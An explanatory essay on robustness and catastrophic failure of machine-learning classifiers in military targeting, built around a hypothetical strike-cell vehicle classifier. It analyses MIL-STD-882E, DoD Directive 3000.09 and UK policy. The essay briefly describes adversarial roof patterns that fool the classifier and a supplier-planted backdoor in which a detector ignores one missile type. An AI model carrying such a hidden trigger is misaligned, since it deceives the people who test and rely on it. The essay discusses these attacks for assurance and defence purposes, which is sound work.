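# Robustness and catastrophic failure in machine learning for critical defence tasks

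## What robustness, catastrophic failure and human control mean

Robustness in machine learning is a system's ability to maintain its required performance when conditions change, inputs are unfamiliar or an opponent interferes. Armed forces use learning systems to identify targets, analyse intelligence, fly aircraft and warn of attack. A single error in any of these tasks can kill many people or, if it is a false warning, start a conflict. Military safety standards set less demanding requirements for software when a person can intervene before it does harm. Whether this is justified depends on how many of the machine's errors people catch.

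A hypothetical image classifier labels vehicles for a strike cell, the staff who select targets and direct attacks on them. A drone sends pictures to the cell. The classifier gives each vehicle one of six labels (tank, armoured carrier, missile launcher, lorry, bus, ambulance) and a score for how strongly the picture matches that label. An analyst looks at the picture and the label, and an officer decides whether to attack. Similar software, which detects and identifies objects for surveillance, is the first example of AI within the scope of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the ministry's staff.

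### How the classifier learns

Nobody writes down for the classifier what a tank looks like. Its developers collect pictures, people attach the correct label to each, and a training program then adjusts the model, a mathematical function with perhaps millions of internal numbers, until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. More exactly, if the training set holds pictures x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, and f is the model with internal numbers θ, training looks for values of θ that make the average penalty

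(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where ℓ is large for a wrong label and close to zero for a right one. As Ben Braiek and Khomh explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), the method assumes that the pictures the model meets in use come from the same statistical distribution as the pictures it learned from.

Training therefore determines the model's behaviour only where there are examples, but the model returns scores for any grid of pixels. If the drone films a combine harvester, a classifier of the usual design divides its score among its six labels, and one label scores highest. No line of code specifies which, and no engineer can tell from the design. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may produce models that agree on ordinary tanks and disagree on the harvester. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a test based on this effect, in which developers retrain the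 model several times, give every version unusual inputs, and treat disagreement among the versions as a sign that the training process should not be trusted.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A simple example is a model trained on summer pictures and then flown over snow. Shift can also build up over months, as an army repaints its lorries or buys new ones. Some shift is almost unavoidable because a finite training set cannot cover every condition in the world, and developers are familiar with models that perform well in the laboratory and poorly in the field. The security-policy literature calls this weakness brittleness, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) defines as the inability to generalise or adapt beyond a narrow set of assumptions.

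### Robust in what respect, and against what

Most official definitions of robustness go back to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for artificial intelligence vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022). The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) cites that standard when it defines robustness as the ability of AI systems "to maintain their level of performance, as intended by their developers, under any circumstances".

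The last three words cover more conditions than anyone can test. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise nearly the same wording in a related standard on neural networks because it does not specify which aspect of performance must stay stable or which disturbances the system must withstand. They call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and they argue that a system can be robust only in a stated respect against stated changes. Their paper concerns the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but the same argument applies to the strike cell.

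Specifying what should be robust means choosing a performance measure. The cell might care about precision (the share of vehicles labelled as tanks that are tanks) or recall (the share of tanks in view that the classifier labels as tanks). Improving one usually worsens the other. A commander who fears hitting a bus wants precision to hold up in bad weather, while one who fears missing a launcher wants recall to hold up.

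For "to what", Tamponi and colleagues draw on another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, which names six kinds of threat. Each has a plain counterpart in the strike cell:

- **Unseen data:** a rocket launcher welded onto a farm pickup, of which the training set held no example.
- **Biased data:** a training set in which nearly every lorry was part of a military column, so that the model has learned to treat a column of aid lorries as military.
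- **Adversarial data:** a pattern that the enemy paints on a tank's roof because it makes the classifier answer "bus".
- **Invalid data:** half a frame, or a thermal picture where the model expects colour.
- **External interference:** jamming that corrupts the video link.
- **Environmental conditions:** dust, snow, smoke and low sun.

The painted roof differs from the other cases because an opponent, unlike snow, searches for pictures on which the classifier fails. This difference matters a good deal for defence. Alhajjar (2022), of the US Military Academy, observes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the designers of machine learning techniques did not have intelligent opponents in mind. A test on a thousand randomly chosen pictures estimates how often the classifier errs when nobody is trying to make it err, but gives little guidance on what happens when someone is.

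An opponent can also attack before the system is in the field. In *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) set out the programme of a NATO research group that starts from the training phase. They ask whether a supplier could train a missile detector to report nothing when one particular type of missile appears, in a model too large and complex for the customer ever to find the manipulation. The equivalent in the strike cell is a classifier that labels one type of launcher as a lorry and performs perfectly on everything else. It would pass an acceptance test unless the testers happened to include that launcher. The group treats robustness in operation as a further problem, since an enemy who can predict what the sensors will deliver can feed them fakes. For accountability, it also wants a record made at the time of the decision, so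 that someone can later check why the system recommended what it did.

### Operating conditions

Engineers replace "any circumstances" with a list of operating conditions. These are the range of places, weather, sensors, targets and opponents for which a system's makers have specified and tested it. Both the European and the British documents call this the "operational design domain". For the classifier, the list might consist of daylight, a colour camera, a height between 500 and 2,000 metres, temperate farmland, six vehicle types and no deliberate deception. Such a list is useful mainly because readers can see at once what it excludes.

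The list also differs between civil and military use. When British forces buy a civil robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, the UK Ministry of Defence requires them to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and the conditions of war, and to test how much performance drops as a result. This rule would cover a drone whose classifier was first used to count motorway traffic. A classifier that runs on a desktop computer in the strike cell counts as a "digital system", for which the directive recommends identifying the operating conditions but does not require it. The distinction is a little odd, given that both machines might contain the same model.

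Once the possible changes are listed, robustness can be defined exactly. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust if no change within a stated domain D pushes its performance below a permitted tolerance level t. If performance is measured by accuracy, and A(d) is the model's accuracy under change d, this means A(d) ≥ t for every d in D. Someone still has to choose D and t, and the choice of t depends on the stakes. A large loss of accuracy is tolerable in a spam filter but not in a system that advises doctors.

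### Steadily bad

One common measure of robustness, which Ben Braiek and Khomh set out, divides a model's accuracy under a disturbance by its accuracy on clean data, so a score near 1 indicates a robust model. Suppose one classifier correctly identifies 60 vehicles in 100 in clear air and 59 in haze, while a second identifies 95 and 86. The first scores 0.98 and the second 0.91, although the second is more accurate in both conditions. A robust model must therefore also meet its performance requirement, which the ratio alone cannot show. A draft third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks uses a separate term, stability, for output that does not vary under specified disturbances. Under that definition, a classifier that labels everything a lorry is perfectly stable, even though it is useless.

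Older software engineering could define robustness in terms of correct behaviour. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), a reference work for the profession, preserves a 2010 definition under which a robust component can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". "Correctly" assumes a specification that fixes the right output for each input. A learned classifier has only labelled examples, so the newer definitions require it to maintain a level of performance instead. The European phrase "as intended by their developers" partly restores the requirement of correctness, provided that the developers wrote down what they intended.

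### Three vocabularies

In engineering, reliability has long meant performing as required for a stated time under stated conditions. Official documents disagree on how robustness relates to it. In the first part of the 24029 series, ISO/IEC (2021) listed robustness and reliability as separate desirable properties, along with safety and security. In the second part, ISO/IEC (2023) noted that the quality model of ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a component of reliability.

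The European Defence Agency's group defines reliability and robustness separately but mixes them in its metrics. It defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". To measure it, the group would test the vehicle classifier on data like the training data, on data with some variation and on deliberately altered inputs. It would also check whether the classifier can recognise data that are altogether different and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Several of these are robustness tests. For robustness, the group suggests measuring delays, errors and deviations, introducing errors, and simulating attacks. It gives no threshold for either property, so an engineer could follow the document and still not know whether the classifier had passed.

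British policy distinguishes robustness from reliability more clearly. The principle of reliability in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". It explains "reliable" (performing as expected within acceptable parameters, which the ministry must keep reviewing) and "secure", but not "robust". *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training card for project teams produced with the ministry's research laboratory, defines a robust system as one that can "handle inputs and scenarios outside its intended design without failing catastrophically". A reliable system performs its intended functions within its defined parameters, and security protects the system and its data against intrusion. By these definitions, the classifier is reliable if it labels tanks correctly over temperate farmland in daylight,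 robust if it makes no catastrophic error when the drone strays over a city at dusk, and secure if nobody has tampered with the model or the video link.

The card is also the only one of these texts to include the severity of a failure in its definition of robustness, though it does not define "catastrophically". The other definitions count errors without regard to their consequences. Two versions of the classifier could each misclassify 20 of 1,000 vehicles in clear air and another 20 of 1,000 in haze. The first version's errors all confuse tanks with armoured carriers, while two of the second's label a full bus as an armoured carrier. Both versions are 98 per cent accurate and have a robustness score of exactly 1, but no officer would regard them as equivalent. The tolerance level t can reflect the stakes of the application as a whole, as Ben Braiek and Khomh, and Tamponi and colleagues,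 say it should, but it cannot distinguish a harmless error from a lethal one when accuracy counts them equally.

### Catastrophic failure

A catastrophic failure is one that causes death or comparable irreversible harm, regardless of the system's average performance. The strike cell can fail catastrophically in two opposite ways. If it attacks the bus, that is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. If the classifier labels a launcher as a lorry and the launcher then fires on a barracks, people die even though there was no unintended engagement. Military safety standards sort such outcomes into severity categories, which partly determine the level of rigour, meaning the amount of analysis and testing the software must undergo.

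The definition applies to the whole chain of camera, model, analyst, officer and weapon, whereas every measure described so far applies only to the model. When the classifier labels a bus an "armoured carrier", the error becomes a catastrophe only if the analyst agrees, the officer approves and the weapon hits. Even good robustness figures therefore do not translate directly into a risk of death, which also depends heavily on the people in the chain. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that wrong behaviour may be subtle in digital systems, which output information rather than movement, and that credible but incorrect outputs may mislead the operators who rely on them.

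Designers can partly choose what a system does after a fault. A fail-stop system halts safely. If the video link breaks up, for example, the classifier could withhold its labels and pass the raw pictures to the analyst. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps at a reduced level. The classifier might stop naming types and mark only "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Stopping suits a strike cell that can postpone an attack, but not the software that keeps an aircraft in the air, or a missile-warning system, where failing to give a warning is itself dangerous. An enemy who learns that smoke makes the classifier shut down can also use smoke to disable it.

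Both designs depend on something detecting the fault, which can be difficult with learned models. A broken camera is easy to notice because it sends no picture, but a classifier that has mistaken a bus for an armoured carrier still returns a label and a score as usual. Standard measures of service can miss the problem too. The European Defence Agency's group computes availability as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. By this measure, a classifier that runs continuously while mislabelling buses has excellent availability unless someone counts each wrong label as a failure.

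Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two partial remedies. The first is to have the model estimate the uncertainty of its labels, so that the cell can disregard labels with high uncertainty. But these estimates are also statistical inferences from the training data, and they are least reliable on unusual inputs, where the cell needs them most. The second is a separate detector that flags pictures too far from the training data and excludes the model's labels for them from the decision. This brings the classifier closer to a true fail-stop system, at least for the unfamiliar pictures that the detector flags.

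### In, on and out of the loop

The remaining safeguard is a person, whose role is described by three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without further human involvement once someone has switched it on. For weapons, the European Defence Agency's group adopts a finer scale from the legal and ethical work of Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. The upper three levels of that scale match these phrases.

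| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing in the choice of target | Selects the target and starts the attack | |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | |
| L3 | Selects targets | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| L4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, can override and abort | On the loop |
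| L5 | Selects targets and attacks on the basis of mission goals | Sets the goals beforehand | Out of the loop |

The level depends on how the model is used. If the analyst searches the pictures herself and consults the classifier only on doubtful vehicles, the cell is working at about L1. If the software proposes a list and the officer picks from it, the cell is at L2. If the software nominates one vehicle and waits for approval, the cell is at L3. The same model, loaded onto a drone that dives at whatever it labels "tank", operates at L4 or L5. The model is equally accurate in each case, but at higher levels people have less chance to catch a wrong label before it leads to an explosion.

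The word "autonomous" does not reliably mark these differences, because organisations define it differently. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. The diving drone pursues the goal it was given, so under this definition it is automated. The UK Ministry of Defence calls a system autonomous if it can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, even where oversight is present, so the drone may well qualify. The ministry's safeguard is "meaningful human control", which it wants to achieve through human involvement appropriate to the context, at every stage from design to use. This wording does not by itself require a person to approve each attack. The European Defence Agency's group, following NATO, lists under "governability" the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage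 or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is a fail-stop design in which a person may have to detect the problem.

A person can be formally in the loop and still have almost no control over the decision. An officer who sees only the label "armoured carrier" cannot discover that the vehicle is a bus. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, project teams identify the alternative sources of information, to understand how much the AI influences the decision. Even when people can see the image, they tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it did not flag, which is known as automation bias. Overlooking what was not flagged matters especially at L2 and L3, because a launcher that the software has labelled as a lorry never reaches the list that the officer is asked to check.

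How much the human check helps depends on the miss fraction, m, which is the share of the machine's errors that the check fails to catch. If the classifier gives 20 civilian vehicles in 1,000 a military label and the cell's staff stop 15 of them, 5 get through, and m is 5/20, or 0.25. If the machine errs at rate p, errors pass the check at rate p × m. At L5 nobody checks, so m is 1. At L4, m includes the errors that the supervisor noticed too late to abort. At L3, m could in principle be close to zero, but a single figure may make the system look safer than it is, because haze that hides the shape of a bus from the classifier also hides it from the analyst, and the errors that are hardest for people to catch may be harmful ones.

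## What military safety standards and policies require

Several of the standards and policies described below set weaker requirements for a system when a person has to approve its actions, but none gives a value for m, the share of the machine's errors that the human check fails to catch. These documents are good evidence of the analyses, tests and signatures that an armed force requires on paper. They cannot show whether programmes comply, which auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office assess, or how often the finished systems fail.

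### Severity, probability and signatures

The most detailed of the documents is *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the system-safety standard of the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the US government now also calls the Department of War. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1, an amendment of September 2023, as the most current version. According to DeLuca (2024), a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the responsible working group recommended one. No such edition appears to have come out. The tables described here come from the 2012 text.

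Gill's (2012) conference presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, lists the eight steps of the process. A programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, identifies measures to reduce that risk, reduces it, verifies the reduction, has someone accept the remaining risk, and manages the risk for the rest of the system's life. The assessment and acceptance steps matter most for the strike cell.

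To assess a hazard, engineers first assign it one of four severity categories based on its worst credible result. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers injuries that cause at least one lost working day, or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less severe is "negligible". Because the scale has no category above "catastrophic", it gives the same rating to the loss of a $12 million drone, the death of one passenger, and a false warning that starts a war.

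The engineers then estimate how probable the result is over the life of one item, such as one drone. The standard describes the levels in words, and an appendix gives example figures for them. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
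| Probable: from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: from 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur. A catastrophic hazard that has not been eliminated is rated at least medium, however improbable it is.

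Because the figures apply to a whole service life, they are much stricter for each decision than they look. Suppose that a drone's classifier labels 50,000 vehicles before the drone retires, and that each label carries an independent chance q of causing a wrongful death. The chance of at least one such death is

1 − (1 − q)^50,000,

which is close to 50,000 × q when q is very small. If q is one in ten million, the result is about 0.005. This is "occasional", and the risk is high. To reach "remote", q must be below about 2 in 100 million, and to reach "improbable", below about 2 in 100 billion. In the strike cell described earlier, 5 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 got past the staff with a military label. If each of them led to a fatal attack, the chance of a death would pass 1 in 10, the threshold for "frequent", after 22 vehicles. Whether anyone can demonstrate the smaller probabilities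 by testing is a separate problem.

Under DoD's acquisition rules, the level of risk determines who must accept it. The programme manager may accept a low or medium risk. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, must accept a serious risk, and the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of the service concerned, must accept a high one. A representative of the future users must also formally agree to serious and high risks. These approvals must be in place before the programme exposes people to the hazard.

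The standard therefore does not forbid a system in any cell of the matrix. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. If a hazard could kill a busload of people and has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so over the life of each drone, it is "unacceptable" unless the acquisition executive signs for it. This policy is defensible because an armed force cannot avoid lethal equipment, and the signature makes an identifiable official answerable for the decision. But "unacceptable" then means only that the probability is high enough to require a more senior person's signature, and an official under pressure to deliver a weapon can lawfully accept a risk that another official would refuse.

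Which deaths the standard covers is also unclear. It applies to mishaps, meaning events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. An explosion in the drone's hangar is clearly a mishap. But if the officer attacks a bus, believing it is an armoured carrier, the weapon works as designed and hits the vehicle the officer chose, so a safety engineer might treat the deaths as a question for the laws of war. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) touches on this gap by connecting Change 1 with the department's plan for reducing civilian harm.

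The standard also requires engineers to prefer some ways of reducing a risk to others. The best is to choose a design without the hazard, followed by altering the design, adding engineered safety devices, and adding warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on these alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. An officer's approval of each target is largely a matter of procedure and training, so this ranking places it among the weakest protections the strike cell could have.

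### How human control lowers the demand on software

Software gets different treatment because engineers can seldom estimate how probable its failure is. A factory can test a thousand identical valves until they break, but it has no comparable history for a new program. In place of probability, MIL-STD-882E uses the degree of control that the software has over the hazard. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a set of slides for a conference of the US National Defense Industrial Association, describes this step as part of the mandatory process. The standard defines five software control categories:

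1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing else can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also includes software that displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap.
3. **Redundant fault-tolerant:** the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and the system has several independent safeguards against each hazard.
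4. **Influential:** the software supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

Combining the category with the severity of the hazard gives a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

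| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigour. If a programme leaves the required work undone, it must record a corresponding level of risk, and its manager must choose between paying for the work and seeking formal acceptance of that risk:

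| Index | Required safety work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None |

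If the vehicle classifier labels a bus as an armoured carrier and people die, the severity is catastrophic however the armed force uses the model. On a drone that dives at whatever it labels "tank" or "armoured carrier", with no link to an operator, the classifier belongs in category 1 and its index is 1, so the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. In the strike cell, the classifier only gives its label to an analyst and an officer. If the programme places it in category 4 for this use, its index is 3, and the programme does not have to analyse the detailed design or the code.

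The two programmes also need different officials to accept the risk, even though the bus, the model and the wrong label are the same. If the drone programme skips the work, the recorded risk is high and only the acquisition executive can accept it, whereas if the strike-cell programme skips its smaller share, the recorded risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it alone.

Category 4 is the most favourable reading for the strike cell, and a strict assessor might reject it. An officer who decides on an attack is making a critical decision, which suggests category 3 and an index of 2. But category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an analyst and an officer who look at the same hazy picture are hardly independent. The classifier can also make the opposite error and label a launcher as a lorry. If the launcher is about to fire on a barracks, only prompt action by an operator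 can prevent the deaths. Software that displays a warning that calls for such action belongs in category 2, and its index for a catastrophic hazard is 1. A missile-warning display can therefore need as much safety work as a weapon with no operator, even though a person reads the display and makes the decision.

Supervision without approval also does not lower the demand when the hazard is catastrophic. A drone that attacks by itself while an operator watches and can abort might qualify for category 2, but the index is still 1. The table lowers the demand only when a person must complete the action or when the software merely informs a decision. In the vocabulary of human control, the human must be in the loop, rather than on the loop, for a reduction to be possible.

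A reduction is reasonable if people catch enough errors to make up for it. Suppose that the autonomous drone gives a fatal label at rate p₁ and the advisory system at rate p₂. Equal numbers of errors reach the target when

p₂ × m = p₁, or p₂ = p₁ / m.

For the same result, the advisory classifier may err four times as often as the autonomous one if m is 0.25, but only 1.25 times as often if m is 0.8. The standard does not attach an error rate to any level of rigour, so its tables cannot be used to work out which value of m would justify dropping two levels. The classification also does not require a programme to measure how well its operators check, which would be difficult at present. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for people who test these systems during development, states that the department's models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems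 are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

The tables also suit conventional software better than learned models. Analysing a conventional program's code can reveal the faulty line that would cause a mishap. A classifier's labels come from its training, not its code, so a reviewer could read every line without learning how the model will label a bus in haze. The work that the strike cell avoids may therefore have been of limited use for the learned part of the system, and most of the assurance must come from testing, which both versions need. As of 2023, MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning, according to Green, who spoke on AI safety at a US defence conference that year. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on US defence procurement, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the hazards that programmes must assess under the standard, but requiring an assessment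 does not give programmes a method for it.

### DoD Directive 3000.09

MIL-STD-882E applies to every kind of military equipment. Weapons that choose or help to choose their targets are also subject to DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It is meant to assign responsibilities for such weapons and to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

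The new directive defines failure broadly, as a real or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A robust classifier would have to maintain its performance under most of these conditions. Because the list includes human error, the analyst and the officer also count as components that can fail under this definition.

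The directive's definition of failure explains "minimize" as making unintended engagements rare and limited enough to be "acceptable" while the weapon still carries out its mission. It rules out the reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires. That clarification is sensible, since a classifier that labelled everything a lorry would never cause an attack on a bus. But the directive does not say what level is acceptable. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the work of setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

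The demand for robustness has the same character. Weapons must go through realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in three things: that they function as anticipated against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, that they complete attacks within limits consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and that they are "sufficiently robust" to minimise failures. Neither phrase has a number behind it. More concrete are some duties that matter especially for learning systems:

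- Tests of a weapon that uses AI must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or its surroundings that call for further testing, which amounts to a watch for distribution shift.
- After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.

These three duties apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must meet stricter versions of the first two before fielding. Tests must have shown that reprogramming is quick enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use, and monitoring must also cover the data inputs and how units use the weapon. The same general requirement for sufficient robustness applies when an operator selects the target, but the directive requires less proof.

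Another rule requires the weapon to complete an attack within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off, which is fail-stop behaviour, or obtain further instructions from the operator, which puts a person back in the loop. If the strike cell sent a drone to attack tanks on one stretch of road within twenty minutes, the drone would have to break off or request instructions when the time ran out. The rule works well for limits that a machine can measure, such as time and position, but gives little protection against a confident mistake. If the drone finds a bus on the right road at the right time and labels it "tank", every limit appears satisfied, so nothing triggers a stop or a request for instructions.

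The directive centres on unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force "against" people or objects that were not the intended targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised this 2023 definition. The earlier directive, DoD (2012), referred to force "resulting in damage to" such people or objects. If a missile hits a tank and the blast kills passengers in a passing bus, the older wording, on a plain reading, covers the passengers because the force harmed people whom nobody meant to target. Under the newer wording, the force was "against" the tank, so the passengers' deaths count only if the collateral damage was unacceptable.

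Both versions depend on human intention, and the directive does not settle whether an attack counts as unintended when a person approves it because of a machine's error. Suppose the classifier labels a bus "armoured carrier" and the officer approves an attack on it. An investigator could call this an unintended engagement because the officer meant to attack soldiers. A defender of the system could answer that the officer looked at that vehicle and chose it. On the second view, human approval turns the machine's error into an intended attack, and the errors that make up m, those that the check fails to catch, would drop out of the statistics.

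### Which weapons need senior approval

For some weapons, the directive also requires senior officials to give their approval before formal development begins. These officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon without these approvals may not proceed, so in this respect the directive is stricter than the risk matrix.

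Whether a weapon needs the review depends mostly on who selects the target. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. (The term means something different in MIL-STD-882E, where semi-autonomous software does control the hazardous hardware.) A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a type of tank does not, so an operator who tells a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model has not selected a target under the directive.

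Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are three kinds of autonomous weapon, all of them limited to attacking objects:

- supervised systems that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

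The first exemption is understandable for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because they arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Using the gun safely still depends on the system correctly classifying the incoming object as a missile rather than an airliner.

On the five-level scale of human control, a weapon at L1, L2 or L3 does not need the senior review because a person selects or approves the target. The diving drone is at L4 or L5, so it needs the review. Like the safety standard, the directive requires less when a person has control, but it goes further in one way by removing the review completely. Neither the directive nor the software table requires anyone to establish how well the operator checks. The directive requires training, understandable displays and clear ways to switch functions off for all these weapons, which should help, but it sets no minimum share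 of wrong nominations that an operator must catch.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as the drone that films vehicles for the strike cell, or to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It covers functions that identify targets and cue them to operators when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon. But a classifier on a desktop computer, separate from any weapon, could well count as an ordinary information system, even though an error in it can still kill the people on the bus. Software that warns of a missile attack could well be classed the same way, although a false warning might have far worse results than one misdirected drone.

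A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The text does not specify whether retraining a classifier on new images counts as such a change. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review entirely in cases of urgent military need. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

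*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when DefenseScoop asked about the review process, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. An outsider can therefore read the rules in full without learning how many weapons officials have approved or refused, or what error rate they considered acceptable.

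### The order to revise the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which followed the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. The deadline passed before the end of September, but no updated directive appears to have been published by early October, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

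The memorandum does define the properties it calls for. Its definition of reliability is close to the usual engineering one. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. The definition of robustness is demanding because it covers conditions for which nobody specified or tested the system. A strict reading would require the vehicle classifier to keep working over a city at dusk even though its makers intended it for farmland in daylight. But the memorandum does not set the level of performance, so a programme could meet the definition with a very low one. The White House also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, which might eventually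 supply some of the missing figures.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that was approved in April but that the Joint Staff has not published. The revision describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the revision if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about future systems.

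Under the existing rules, such a change would make the safety requirements stricter. If the strike cell's classifier began to initiate attacks while the officer only monitored them, it would move from category 4 to category 2 or 1 under MIL-STD-882E. Its index would go from 3 to 1, and the analysis of design and code would become compulsory again. Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon would become autonomous and would need the senior review unless a defensive exemption applied. According to the guidebook for testers, when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to those who design, develop and test it. The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and that "black box" components have unknown performance in untested scenarios. A revised directive could alter the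 requirements at the same time as the doctrine changes.

### British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI is the first part of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers the ministry's use of AI in general, not only in weapons. The desktop classifier in the strike cell is clearly within its scope.

JSP 936 mainly requires project teams to state their claims about reliability and robustness and to provide evidence for them. Its rules on operating conditions and the "military delta" do not set a general error rate that a target classifier must achieve. Neither does the ministry's principle of reliability or the American directive, so someone in the project has to choose one.

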